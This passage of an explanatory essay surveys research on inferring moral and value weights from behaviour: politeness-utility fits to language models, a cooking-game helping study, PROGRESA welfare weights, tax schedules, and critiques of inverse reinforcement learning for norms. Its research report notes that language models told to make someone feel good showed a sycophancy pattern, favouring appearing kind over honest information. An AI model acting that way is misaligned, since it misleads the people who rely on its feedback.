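Researchers can also fit value weights to the behaviour of a machine. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, do this with a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain how people give awkward feedback. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, an acquaintance privately gives it a rating from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the acquaintance would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of each remark rises exponentially with its total utility:

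utility = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. Kindness is the number of stars the listener will, on average, think the cake got. Presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. Another parameter, φ, sets that balance, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

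Suppose the cake deserves one star. If the speaker says "terrible", the listener assigns a probability of 0.6 to the true rating and expects 1.5 stars. If she says "amazing", the listener assigns the true rating a probability of 0.05 and expects 4 stars. "Terrible" therefore scores higher on information by ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, while "amazing" scores higher on kindness by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Leaving presentation aside, a speaker who weights information and kindness equally would be undecided, and one who gives kindness slightly more weight would favour "amazing".

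Murthy and colleagues applied the model to commercial systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that date from early 2025 or before and have since been replaced. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that didn't, so they leaned more towards appearing informative. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions shift people's. Systems told to make someone feel good had a low φ, a high weight on presentation, and low weights on information and actual kindness, which is the pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

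To find out what training changes, they trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two sets of feedback data with each of two algorithms, DPO and PPO (which trains the model against a separate reward model). They fitted the weights repeatedly during training for all eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Feedback data that emphasised following instructions and truthfulness raised the weight on information, and data that emphasised harmlessness generally led to a higher weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the algorithm. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, whichever feedback it received. The comparison of algorithms is less conclusive, because each ran for only one pass through the data and the reward model used with PPO had been trained partly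 on the same two datasets.

These weights summarise choices among eight fixed remarks in one kind of social situation. They don't show that a language model contains three separate goals, because the fitting procedure would return three weights for any pattern of answers. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the three goals come from studies of people and may not be the best description of a language model. On held-out data, the fitted weights had about half the prediction error of weights drawn at random (0.03 against 0.06). A comparison with a rival set of goals would have been a stronger test, because random weights are easy to beat.

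The weights for people and language models are also based on different units. The human weights come from the original study, in which speakers rated things from zero to three hearts, while the language models used one to five stars. Kindness is measured directly in hearts or stars, so the 2.5 stars in the cake example become about 1.9 hearts. A speaker making the same trade-off would need a weight on kindness a third larger on the heart scale, so equal weights for a person and a language model would not indicate equal concern for the baker's feelings.

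## What has been recovered from real human choices?

Most of the demonstrators so far have been computer programs whose weights the researchers had set and then tried to recover. Some studies used real people, such as taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and Borlänge, but they examined route choices and did not look for moral rules. Two studies from 2025 inferred moral weights from real decisions. One used a cooking game in which players could give up some of their time to help a stranger, and the other used the Mexican government's decisions about which poor households to prioritise for a cash transfer.

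### Helping a stranger in a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research on the two groups, the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

All participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. A chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points, as often as possible in 60 seconds. In the participant's kitchen, the onions were close to the stove. A second chef in the adjoining kitchen had to walk much further for each onion, and asked for help whenever it passed the participant's side empty-handed. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a shared counter, but this left less time to make soup. Participants did not know that the other chef was a program.

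In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), or about one onion for every four soups. White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21), or about one for every seven. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001), but it is less than half a standard deviation. Individuals varied much more than the groups did, so a person's group would be a poor guide to how much they would share.

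In the second round, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, and the program helped a random half of them. Those it had helped shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. The gap between the cultural groups in the first round was a factor of 1.7, and was statistically significant only in that round. One minute of help therefore changed behaviour about as much as the cultural difference under study. A weight inferred from the first round describes how people treat a stranger who has not yet done anything for them.

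### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues made demonstrations by cutting the first round into short traces, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended in sharing. A soup takes three onions, so the other 2,482 traces could have made at most 827 soups, and the pooled traces therefore contain at least 0.58 shared onions per soup. This is far above either group's average, perhaps because some participants shared a lot and delivered few soups or none. If so, those participants count for more in the training data than in the averages.

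Oliveira and colleagues trained one reward function on the Latino participants' traces and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained two more, one on only the traces that ended in sharing and one on only those that ended in cooking. Each reward function was a neural network with 18 hand-chosen inputs, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. They trained the networks using the maximum-entropy gradient.

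With the learned reward for an onion in one's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. It was 1 for the sharing traces and 0 for the cooking traces.

They also calculated a *sharing ratio*, the average reward per step on the way to the shared counter divided by the average on the way to the pot, with each step's reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the steps towards the counter average 0.3 and those towards the pot average 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio was highest for the reward trained on sharing traces, followed by the Latino group's reward, the White group's and the one trained on cooking traces. Even the reward trained on cooking traces had a ratio above zero, because the two paths share features, such as holding an onion.

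The learned rewards therefore rank the groups in the same order as their behaviour does, but the sizes of the rewards are much harder to interpret. The Latino group's value is 3.4 times the White group's, although Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as often, and a weight of 0.27 is not in seconds or points. All the training data came from one kitchen, where sharing an onion always took the same detour, so the size of the weight depends on the assumed form of people's errors, as with the commuter who is offered a 4-minute saving every morning. If participants had played in kitchens with the counter at different distances, the researchers could have estimated how many seconds people would give up to help.

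### New kitchens and a new task

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards carry over to six new layouts, made by moving the chef, the onions and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, about the same number in one and more in two. Without further training, the Latino group's reward gave a higher sharing ratio than the White group's in all six. Both ratios were relatively high in the three layouts where sharing took fewer steps. The researchers did not have people play in these layouts, so the result shows that the Latino group's reward still produces more sharing than the White group's, but not that either reward predicts how people would behave there.

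The researchers then reused the learned values in a task about money. One agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit (80% of the time) or 2 units (20%). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives only 2. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. In the first agent's reward, the researchers replaced "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", keeping the value learned for each. They added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent ran out of money.

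A rough calculation shows when each reward favours donating. One donated unit keeps the other agent from running out for about one step, which is worth 0.27 under the Latino group's reward and 0.08 under the White group's. Running out lowers the donor's reward by 2 for each step, since it loses the reward of 1 and incurs the penalty of 1. Donating is therefore worthwhile when the chance of needing that unit later is below about 13.5% with the first reward and 4% with the second. Consistent with this, the simulated agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The agent with the Latino group's reward still donated more often when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the odds of a large expense.

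However, the order of the agents follows from the order of the two weights they were given. The test shows what a machine would do with these weights, but nobody checked whether the participants would be equally generous with money. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that if their behaviour did not match the agents', the AI would be culturally misaligned. They have good reason to expect a mismatch, because in a 2007 study they cite, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

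The researchers also linked the two tasks by hand. They matched an onion in a pot to money in hand, although the onion is a step towards scoring points and the money protects against ruin. A different match would have produced different donations from the same learned reward.

Several features of the experiment limit what the weights can mean even within the game:

- Participants earned a flat fee, $2 for about ten minutes on the main recruitment platform, however many soups they delivered. Helping cost them only points, and Oliveira and colleagues accept that the difference between the groups might change if it cost money.
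- The Latino group was 48% male and the White group 22%, and men shared more in the first round. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics. But they sorted the training traces only by group, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect gender.
- Nobody asked participants why they helped. They may have cared about the other chef or objected to the unfair kitchens, and some may just have wanted the requests to stop.

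In a press release from the University of Washington, Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, said he expected the approach to scale as the data grew in amount and variety, and that a company could tune a system to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. More data would make the averages more precise, but it would not solve the problem of transferring a weight from one task to another. A system tuned to a group's average would also still be wrong about many of the group's members.

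### Weights implied by tax schedules

For years before the game study, economists had been using tax schedules to infer how much weight governments give to different people's welfare. An economist designing a tax system usually chooses the schedule that maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, given that people may work less when taxes rise. The *inverse-optimum* approach starts from the existing schedule and looks for the weights that would make it the best one.

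Hendren (2020) showed that the weight at each income level equals what it costs the government to give people at that level one more dollar. Suppose giving a low earner a dollar costs $1.10, because low earners then work slightly less and pay less tax. Giving a high earner a dollar through a tax cut costs only $0.60, because high earners then earn more and pay back 40 cents. If the government thinks its tax schedule is the best possible, it must think the last dollar of public money does equal good for both groups. It must therefore value a dollar for the low earner 1.10/0.60, or about 1.8, times as much as a dollar for the high earner.

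Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012), in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, found that, on some plausible assumptions about how people's work responds to taxes, the French system implies negative weights on the richest taxpayers. In Hendren's terms, this happens when the government could make the rich better off and raise more revenue by cutting their taxes. Such a tax schedule is compatible with a government that wants the rich to be worse off, but also with one that has underestimated how they respond to taxes.

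Recent work has tried to model people's responses to taxes better, because the inferred weights depend heavily on them. Isaak and Jessen (2026) used German household survey data to simulate how couples jointly decide whether and how much to work. They then simulated small reforms aimed at particular income groups and calculated the weights from the reforms' costs and benefits. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, extended the approach to capital, consumption and labour taxes and public debt. In their model, each group has its own view of how much everyone's welfare should count, and the government combines these views according to each group's political power. A weight inferred from a real tax system therefore reflects political power as well as moral opinion.

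A tax schedule gives only limited evidence about values because this literature usually treats it as depending on one characteristic, income, and affecting one outcome, the money people have left to spend. The Mexican programme let economists study more characteristics and outcomes.

### Who came first in PROGRESA?

PROGRESA was a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) if they went to the doctor or sent their children to school regularly. Within each poor village, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, occupation, housing and whether they spoke an indigenous language.

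Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, asked what values would account for this ranking. A household might rank highly because the transfer would do it a lot of good, or because the policy gives its welfare extra weight. In their model, the value of treating household *i* is the product of these two factors:

Δ*S*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (Σ *b*ⱼ Δ*v*ᵢⱼ + *a*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the welfare weight, which depends on the household's characteristics. Δ*v*ᵢⱼ is the effect of the transfer on outcome *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the weight on that outcome. The outcomes are consumption per person, days young children are ill and school days missed. The constant *a* is the value of giving the transfer regardless of its effect on these outcomes.

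Suppose the transfer would do household A 1.5 times as much good as household B. A government that weighted their welfare equally would value treating A 1.5 times as much as treating B. If a government's ranking puts A first but implies that it values treating A only 1.2 times as much, the implied welfare weight on A is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8 times the weight on B.

To fit the weights, the researchers treat the ranking as a series of choices. The government picks the top household from all of them, then the next from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a household is proportional to exp(Δ*S*ᵢ). If three households have values of 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability

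*e*² / (*e*² + *e* + 1) = 0.67

and the second then beats the third with probability *e*/(*e* + 1) = 0.73. The ranking as a whole has a probability of 0.49. The method chooses the weights that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households as probable as possible.

This has the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy model, with households in place of trajectories. The random part covers mistakes in the ranking and errors in measuring welfare. The problem has no sequence of states and no planning, so it is closer to inverse optimization than to reinforcement learning. It also has only one demonstration, although that demonstration is very long.

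### Separating the weight from the benefit

PROGRESA had started as an experiment, which made it possible to estimate the benefits. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998, and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the programme raised consumption by about 15% on average and reduced illness by 0.165 days per young child, but had almost no average effect on school attendance. The effects varied a lot, and consumption rose much more in indigenous households than in others.

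Estimates of benefit are not enough to separate the two factors, because welfare weights alone could explain any ranking. We could set every outcome weight to zero and give each kind of household whatever welfare weight matches its place. The researchers therefore need an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much its welfare counts. They let the welfare weight depend on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the head of the household. The benefit can also depend on finer details, such as the number of men over 55 or of women aged 20 to 34.

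Two households can match on all five characteristics but differ in these details, so that one would gain more consumption than the other. If the ranking regularly favours the household that would gain more, the policy must give weight to consumption. Once the outcome weights are known, the welfare weights can be inferred from how the policy ranks households with similar total benefits but different characteristics.

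The weak point is that the poverty score itself used household structure to predict poverty. A household with several young women might rank highly because the formula classed it as poorer, rather than because it would spend more of the transfer. Björkegren and colleagues themselves warn that if the policy favours a kind of neediness that the five characteristics miss, and that is correlated with larger gains in consumption, the method will wrongly attribute this preference to a concern for consumption. Almost all their results were qualitatively the same when they tried other sets of characteristics, which is reassuring, but none of those sets could include unmeasured neediness.

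### What the ranking implied

The table gives the results in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm and close to percentages when they are small. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of Mexican residents. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Characteristic | Effect on ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 60.6 | −17.4 (−22.5 to −4.2) | 6.5 (5.7 to 7.2) |
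| Income 2.7 times as high | −23.7 | −19.0 (−23.4 to −13.8) | −7.1 (−27.0 to 12.9) |
| One more household member | 11.6 | 10.4 (8.2 to 11.8) | 1.5 (−1.8 to 4.8) |
| Head one year older | −2.0 | −1.6 (−2.1 to −1.0) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.5) |
| Head finished middle school | −100.7 | −72.7 (−94.4 to −50.2) | −6.5 (−9.9 to −3.0) |

Indigenous households ranked 61 log points higher than similar households, a factor of about 1.8, but their implied welfare weight was 17 log points lower, or 0.84 times that of other households. They benefited so much more from the transfer that equal weights would have raised their advantage in the ranking to 199 log points.

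The signs for the other characteristics did not change. The ranking was consistent with giving extra weight to poorer and larger households, and with giving households whose head had finished middle school about half the weight of those whose head had not. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the policy gave all households equal weight.

The outcome weights are harder to interpret, because households decide for themselves how to use the money. A family that spends its transfer as it thinks best has already balanced food against savings or schooling, so by its own judgement, moving a peso from one to another would barely change its welfare. A policy based on that judgement would give weight to the transfer itself and none to how the family used it. An outcome weight other than zero therefore implies a different value for the outcome from the family's own, which economists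 call paternalism.

With the constant *a* set to 1, the weight was 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19) on log consumption, −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) on a missed school day and −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) on a child's sick day. On average, 55% of the implied value of treating a household came from giving the transfer itself and about 45% from the rise in consumption. Health and schooling accounted for less than 1%, although policy documents listed both among the programme's aims. Björkegren and colleagues write that the intervals for schooling and sickness both include zero, but the reported schooling interval narrowly excludes it.

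A statistical test strongly rejects the hypothesis that the policy was not paternalistic, with a *p*-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that designers who worried about parents spending too little on their children might have favoured households that would consume the transfer rather than save it. That is possible, but the *p*-value only rules out chance. The result depends almost entirely on the consumption weight, the one that unmeasured neediness would distort.

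### How firm is the negative weight?

The finding about indigenous households reversed between drafts of the project's paper. The earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), reported that the programme gave indigenous households extra weight, enough to move them up the ranking by 13.3 percentiles on average. That version added the welfare weights instead of multiplying them. It estimated benefits with causal forests, a machine-learning method, and found that they varied mainly with income and age. In the next year's draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), the implied weight on indigenous households was about 12% lower than on others.

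The sign also depends on analytical choices in the final version. The main analysis assumes that a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. If each extra peso counts equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive. It is also positive if the method uses only households' eligibility and not their full ranking, or if the researchers drop the exclusion restriction and assume that the policy valued only one outcome. In most of these versions, the weight is still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger benefits explain much of the priority that indigenous households received, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy valued them less than others.

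The weights inferred for the officials also depend on what they believed about the programme's benefits. When they designed the score, nobody had measured how those benefits differed between households. If they assumed that everyone would benefit equally, their own weight on indigenous households was the figure in the ranking column, 61 log points above the others. The figure of −17 assumes that they acted on benefits that researchers estimated later. The commuter example had the same distortion, because the commuter's beliefs about meeting children differed from the designer's probabilities. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the implied values may not be the officials' own if their beliefs differed. They present the method as a tool for correction, since officials who dislike the implied values can change the policy.

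Comparing two versions of a policy partly avoids the problem. In 2003, the government changed the score to give more priority to older and smaller households. With the same estimates of benefit, the new score implied a weight on indigenous households 6.2 log points higher than on other households (0.5 to 19.6). The penalty for education shrank from 73 to 42 log points, and the penalty for income from 19 to 7. Any error in the estimated benefits affects the weights inferred from both scores, so the direction of the change is probably better established than the weight at either date.

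### Asking residents instead

The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents, using a method similar to the one in Saez and Stantcheva's *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2013). That paper proposes judging a tax reform by adding up people's gains and losses, with weights that can reflect popular ideas of fairness.

The 2022 draft describes an earlier wave of the survey, in which respondents saw two households that differed in one characteristic and chose which should receive a benefit. Household A always got 600 pesos per person, while the amount for household B rose line by line from 75 to 2,700. The line where a respondent switched from A to B gives the relative weight. For example, a weight of 6.5 log points on indigenous households means that a respondent is indifferent between 600 pesos for an indigenous household and about 640 for another. The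 researchers tested whether respondents understood the task and removed those who rushed or did not deny choosing at random. In other questions, respondents traded a child's health or schooling against money for the family.

In the 2023 survey, the median resident gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. Residents also gave children's health more weight than it had in the policy, and more than they expected parents to give it. When asked directly, they supported some paternalism, which is consistent with the weights inferred from the ranking.

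The residents' welfare weights are less similar to the policy's than Björkegren and colleagues suggest. The signs agree for income, household size and education, but the residents' intervals for income and size include zero. The policy implied about half as much weight on households with an educated head as on other households, while residents gave them only 6% less. For the weights on outcomes, we can compare only relative sizes, because the researchers had to rescale the survey's weights to match the average size of the policy's.

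Even so, the two sets of values would lead to similar average results. A programme of the same size designed around the residents' answers would have raised average consumption by about 1.4% and cut missed school days from 0.169 to 0.162 per child. It would mainly have changed who received the money, giving indigenous households much more priority. Many households would therefore have gained or lost a transfer, but a designer who looked only at average outcomes could conclude that the disagreement about weights hardly mattered.

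### Whose choices, and what they knew

The studies have complementary strengths, as this comparison shows.

| | Cooking game | PROGRESA |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 300 people, pooled into two groups | A government's scoring formula |
| Cost of favouring someone | Time and points in the game | A lower place for another household |
| What the demonstrator knew about consequences | The scores and the clock were on the screen | Nobody had yet measured who would benefit most |
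| What the researchers knew about consequences | The exact rules of the game | Estimates from a randomised rollout |
| Checks on the weights | The order of the groups and simulated new tasks | Other model assumptions, a later score and a survey |

False beliefs are a smaller problem in the game. Participants had practised the task and could see how many points they gave up with each onion, so a refusal to share is fairly good evidence that they preferred the points. In PROGRESA, the researchers knew more about the policy's consequences than the officials did, so the weights are useful for auditing the policy but unreliable as a description of what its designers wanted.

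It is also unclear whose weights these are. In the game, Oliveira and colleagues fitted one reward to a whole group. The spread in sharing was larger than the average in both groups, so the group's weight may describe few of its members, just as the fitted weight of 10 minutes described neither of the two drivers whose real weights were 5 and 15. PROGRESA applied the same formula to every household, but no single person had chosen it. Officials first classed households as poor or not by their income. A statistical procedure then found the combination of characteristics that best reproduced this classification, and village meetings changed a few of the results. This process produced the weight of −17 log points on indigenous households without any official having to decide on it.

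Neither study tested its weights on new choices by the same demonstrators. This would be easy for the game, because the participants could play the donation task themselves. For PROGRESA, the survey of residents comes closest to an independent check, but its respondents were different people, surveyed 24 years after the ranking. The disagreement over indigenous households could therefore reflect an error in the inferred weight or a real difference between the policy and the public.

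## Does behaviour show what people think is right?

Suppose a designer has solved every problem so far. She knows which features matter to the driver, has allowed for the driver's mistakes and has found a *w* that predicts the driver's choices in any city. This *w* still only describes what the driver does. To use it as a moral weight, the designer needs a reason to think that the driver, or anyone else, believes it is right.

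### Breaking rules that one accepts

Many drivers who speed past schools would say that nobody should speed there. In the earlier example of the 30 km/h limit, a driver who passes the school at 40 has an inferred weight of 2.25 seconds for each km/h over the limit. If she speeds up to 45, the inferred weight falls to 1.8 seconds, though her opinion of speeding may not have changed. She might say that a good driver would go 30, which implies a weight of at least 4 seconds.

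Temptation and habit explain some of this gap, and models of bias try to allow for them. But people also do things calmly and on purpose that they believe are wrong. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to her, or walk out with it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying leaves her 30 better off. If she keeps the trinket even when caught, stealing is worth more than buying whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. A learner that observes such shoppers will learn to steal, and a model of bias would not correct this, because stealing does leave them better off.

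Obedience is hard to interpret too. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that infers obligations by watching others. It treats an action as obligatory if everyone takes it in a given situation, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if it has seen nobody do so. In their supermarket example, it concludes that shoppers must have a basket at some point and later have paid. Leaving without paying is wrong, but nobody would blame a customer for carrying a carton of milk by hand. Scheutz and Little warn that an action the learner treats as obligatory may only be the best one available.

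People draw this distinction easily. Olson summarises research by Turiel and others which found that people's judgements about moral breaches depend less on authority, and apply more generally, than their judgements about breaches of convention. A designer could therefore ask the driver whether using the school street would still be wrong if the council withdrew the rule. The designer can't learn this from her commute while the rule is in force.

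### Learning from exemplary people

A designer could try to avoid copying bad conduct by learning only from people who behave well. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose applying IRL to *moral exemplars*, people whom others regard as morally excellent. Berberich and Diepold follow Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience of particular situations.

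Berberich and Diepold suggest each culture could choose its exemplars democratically, and mention Plutarch's biographies and religious texts as possible sources. But they concede that these texts contain too few examples, in situations too unlike ours. They would instead collect demonstrations from the public on a set of benchmark situations. The contributors would not always act well, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than in daily life because they know someone is recording them.

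Recording people may well bring their conduct closer to what they approve of, but it also removes some of the sacrifice that makes conduct good evidence. A driver in a simulator can keep to 30 km/h without arriving late for anything, so she gives up hardly more than she would by answering a survey.

Voters would also need grounds for choosing one exemplar over another. Suppose the candidates are the two drivers from earlier, whose penalties for using the school street are 5 and 15 minutes. Voters who already think the school matters a great deal will choose the second, so the vote sets the weight and IRL only measures it. They could avoid this circularity by choosing on other grounds, such as a clean accident record or the trust of colleagues. People can often recognise a good driver or nurse without being able to state any weights, and in those cases the demonstrations add information. Each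 field would need its own exemplars, though, since a clean driving record is little evidence of a person's generosity.

Exemplars also do more than duty requires. Arnold and colleagues point out that some norms work like taboos, which people only have to avoid breaking, while others are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. Kindness towards children, for example, ranges from helping a child who has fallen over to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. A weight inferred from someone who found those homes would show what people admire. A machine that applied this weight to its owner's savings would give away far more than most people think they owe.

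Berberich and Diepold argue that the main challenge in many everyday situations is noticing that they call for action, as when an elderly passenger boards a full bus. IRL with a fixed list of features can't learn this from an exemplar, because the designer has already decided which features of a situation it can take into account.

### Checking conduct against what people say

The designer could also ask people for their weights and compare the answers with their behaviour, as the survey of Mexican residents did for a policy. If the driver states a weight of 4 seconds and her speed implies 2.25, the gap doesn't show which figure to trust. She may be failing to act on her beliefs, or she may be giving a respectable answer because it has no consequences for her.

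Other evidence can help decide between these explanations. She might regret the trip, support a speed camera that would catch her too, or blame other drivers for speeding. Blaming and apologising are also behaviour, and are probably better evidence of what she thinks is right than her speed is. But a record of routes and speeds doesn't include them.

A more modest response is to treat the inferred weight as a description that people can criticise. Facts about how people drive don't imply that they ought to drive that way unless we add some moral premise. But a council might still treat a weight as low as 2.25 seconds as a reason to change how people drive, for example by adding speed bumps, without anyone having to build that weight into a car.

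### What a reward leaves out

Arnold and colleagues also object to the form of what IRL learns, which better demonstrators would not change. When people judge an action, they consider the agent's intentions and reasons, the norm that applied, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Someone in a queue can explain that she is waiting for a ticket or that this is how queues work, but a reward function represents neither her reason nor the norm.

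IRL can also make people who share a norm appear to disagree. When someone is in pain, one helper may call a nurse and another may hold the person's hand, though both are following the norm of attending to someone in pain. Arnold and colleagues argue that if the system makes a mistake, IRL gives the designer no rules or values to look up and correct.

That last claim is too strong for the commuter's reward, which has one moral weight that anyone can read and change. It is much more convincing for a neural network. But even a readable weight explains little. A machine could use it to report that it stayed on the main road because breaking the rule counts as 10 minutes and would have saved only 4. The weight doesn't show that the rule protects children, or whether an ambulance may ignore it.

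Some norms also depend on the past. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives the example of rent, which a tenant must pay only if he has not already paid it this month. IRL normally assumes that the reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state contains only the date and the tenant's bank balance, no such reward can express this duty.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this problem with a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of asking for care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent, and the robot should follow the most recent signal. The state records any signal given at that step and whether the robot gave care at the step before. In each of 500 trials, they applied Ng and Russell's method to 30 correct demonstrations, each 30 steps long. The resulting robot did the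 wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps in every trial.

This is weaker evidence about history than it seems. A robot that obeys any new signal and otherwise repeats its last action would follow the norm, and the state contains the information it needs to do this. The inferred reward failed instead because it gave a value to each of the six states but none to actions, and in this simulation the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the action. The same action is therefore best in every state, so no reward of this kind could make the robot respond to the patient. A reward that also depended on actions could have reproduced the demonstrations.

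The rent example doesn't have this flaw. A designer could handle it by adding "rent paid this month" to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer who knows which fact to add practically knows the norm already. Adding the whole history would avoid this choice, but even their small care task has about 2 × 10²³ possible histories after 30 steps. That is less of an obstacle today than in 2018, because language models already treat all the text so far as the state. Their reward can depend on a promise made at the start of a conversation, although what they have learned about promises is still not a rule that anyone can read.

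### Learning rules in logic

Some constraint-learning methods produce rules that people can read. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, alternate between two stages:

1. Use Scobee and Sastry's approach to find the most likely prohibition, here an action in a particular state, and add it to a list of forbidden actions.
2. Search for short logical rules that exclude the forbidden actions and allow all the demonstrated ones. Everything the rules exclude becomes forbidden in the next round.

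In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, the method recovered a single rule, which was never to put a larger disk on a smaller one. In a traffic simulator, it learned to stop at red lights, give way to cars from the right and stay on the road.

Baert and colleagues then used the rules to limit what a new agent could do while it learned to drive. At the junction with traffic lights, an agent without the rules had a 32% chance of breaking at least one during training and a 3.6% chance afterwards. With only the list of forbidden actions from the first stage, the chances were 25% and 1.1%. With the logical rules, both were zero, because one rule covers many situations that the list misses.

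The method also learned "never go west" at a junction where all the roads were one-way. This is absurd as a general norm, but anyone who reads the rule can see that and delete it. If a neural network had learned the same rule, the mistake might go unnoticed until the car reached another junction. The method therefore works well for people who need to correct what a system has learned. It doesn't address the gap between what people do and what they think is right, because Baert and colleagues assume that no demonstrator breaks a rule. The demonstrators were the simulator's own cars, and the researchers supplied concepts such as "car on the right" by hand.

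Those rules concern one moment at a time, whereas *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about the order of events, using temporal logic like that in Kasenberg and Scheutz's work on norm conflicts. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, which it combines and alters at random. A formula scores higher the more of the learner's earlier trajectories it rejects, but scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. The learner then looks for the most rewarding behaviour that obeys the best formula, and the cycle repeats.

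The table shows how well examples of the recovered rules matched the true rules. The last column gives the share of trajectories that obeyed the recovered rule but broke the true one.

| Task | True rule | Broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching a green one | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue areas in that order | 18.5% |
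| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at set stages | 11.2% |

For the first rule, the method also found nearly the right distances, such as 0.205 instead of 0.2 for red areas. Rules for inserting the peg transferred less well. When Cho and colleagues tilted the hole much further than in the demonstrations, the robot broke the true rule in 63.3% of trials. They attribute this partly to their strict measure, which counts a trial as a violation if a single step breaks the rule, and partly to the Lagrangian training, which lets the robot trade violations for reward. So even an explicit prohibition can become a finite penalty when a machine is trained to follow it.

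All the demonstrations obeyed rules that Cho and colleagues chose, and the methods received the features that those rules mention. The experiments show that a learner can recover a rule about sequence, but finding a readable rule doesn't prove that the demonstrator follows one. Kasenberg and colleagues also applied their norm-learning method to 50 simulated agents that pursued random rewards and had no norms. The method still found norms, and in many cases obeying them earned nearly as much reward as the agents had earned.

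### When one scale is not enough

In a weighted sum, enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. Many people deny this about some of their duties, and hold, for example, that nothing could justify torture. Others may give one value *lexical priority*, which means that other values matter only to break ties.

A driver might always pick the trip with the fewest breaches and compare minutes only when two trips have the same number. Unlike a driver with a hard constraint, she still has a best choice when every route involves a breach. Suppose that in a thousand recorded choices, the most time an extra breach would have saved her was 25 minutes. A weight of 26 minutes per breach then reproduces all thousand choices, because the penalty for an extra breach is larger than any time saving in the record, and minutes still decide between trips with equal breaches.

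The same reasoning applies to any finite record. If *M* is the largest difference in minutes between two options and *d* is the smallest nonzero difference in breaches, every *w* above *M*/*d* fits the record perfectly. More data can raise the minimum weight but can't show that the priority is absolute.

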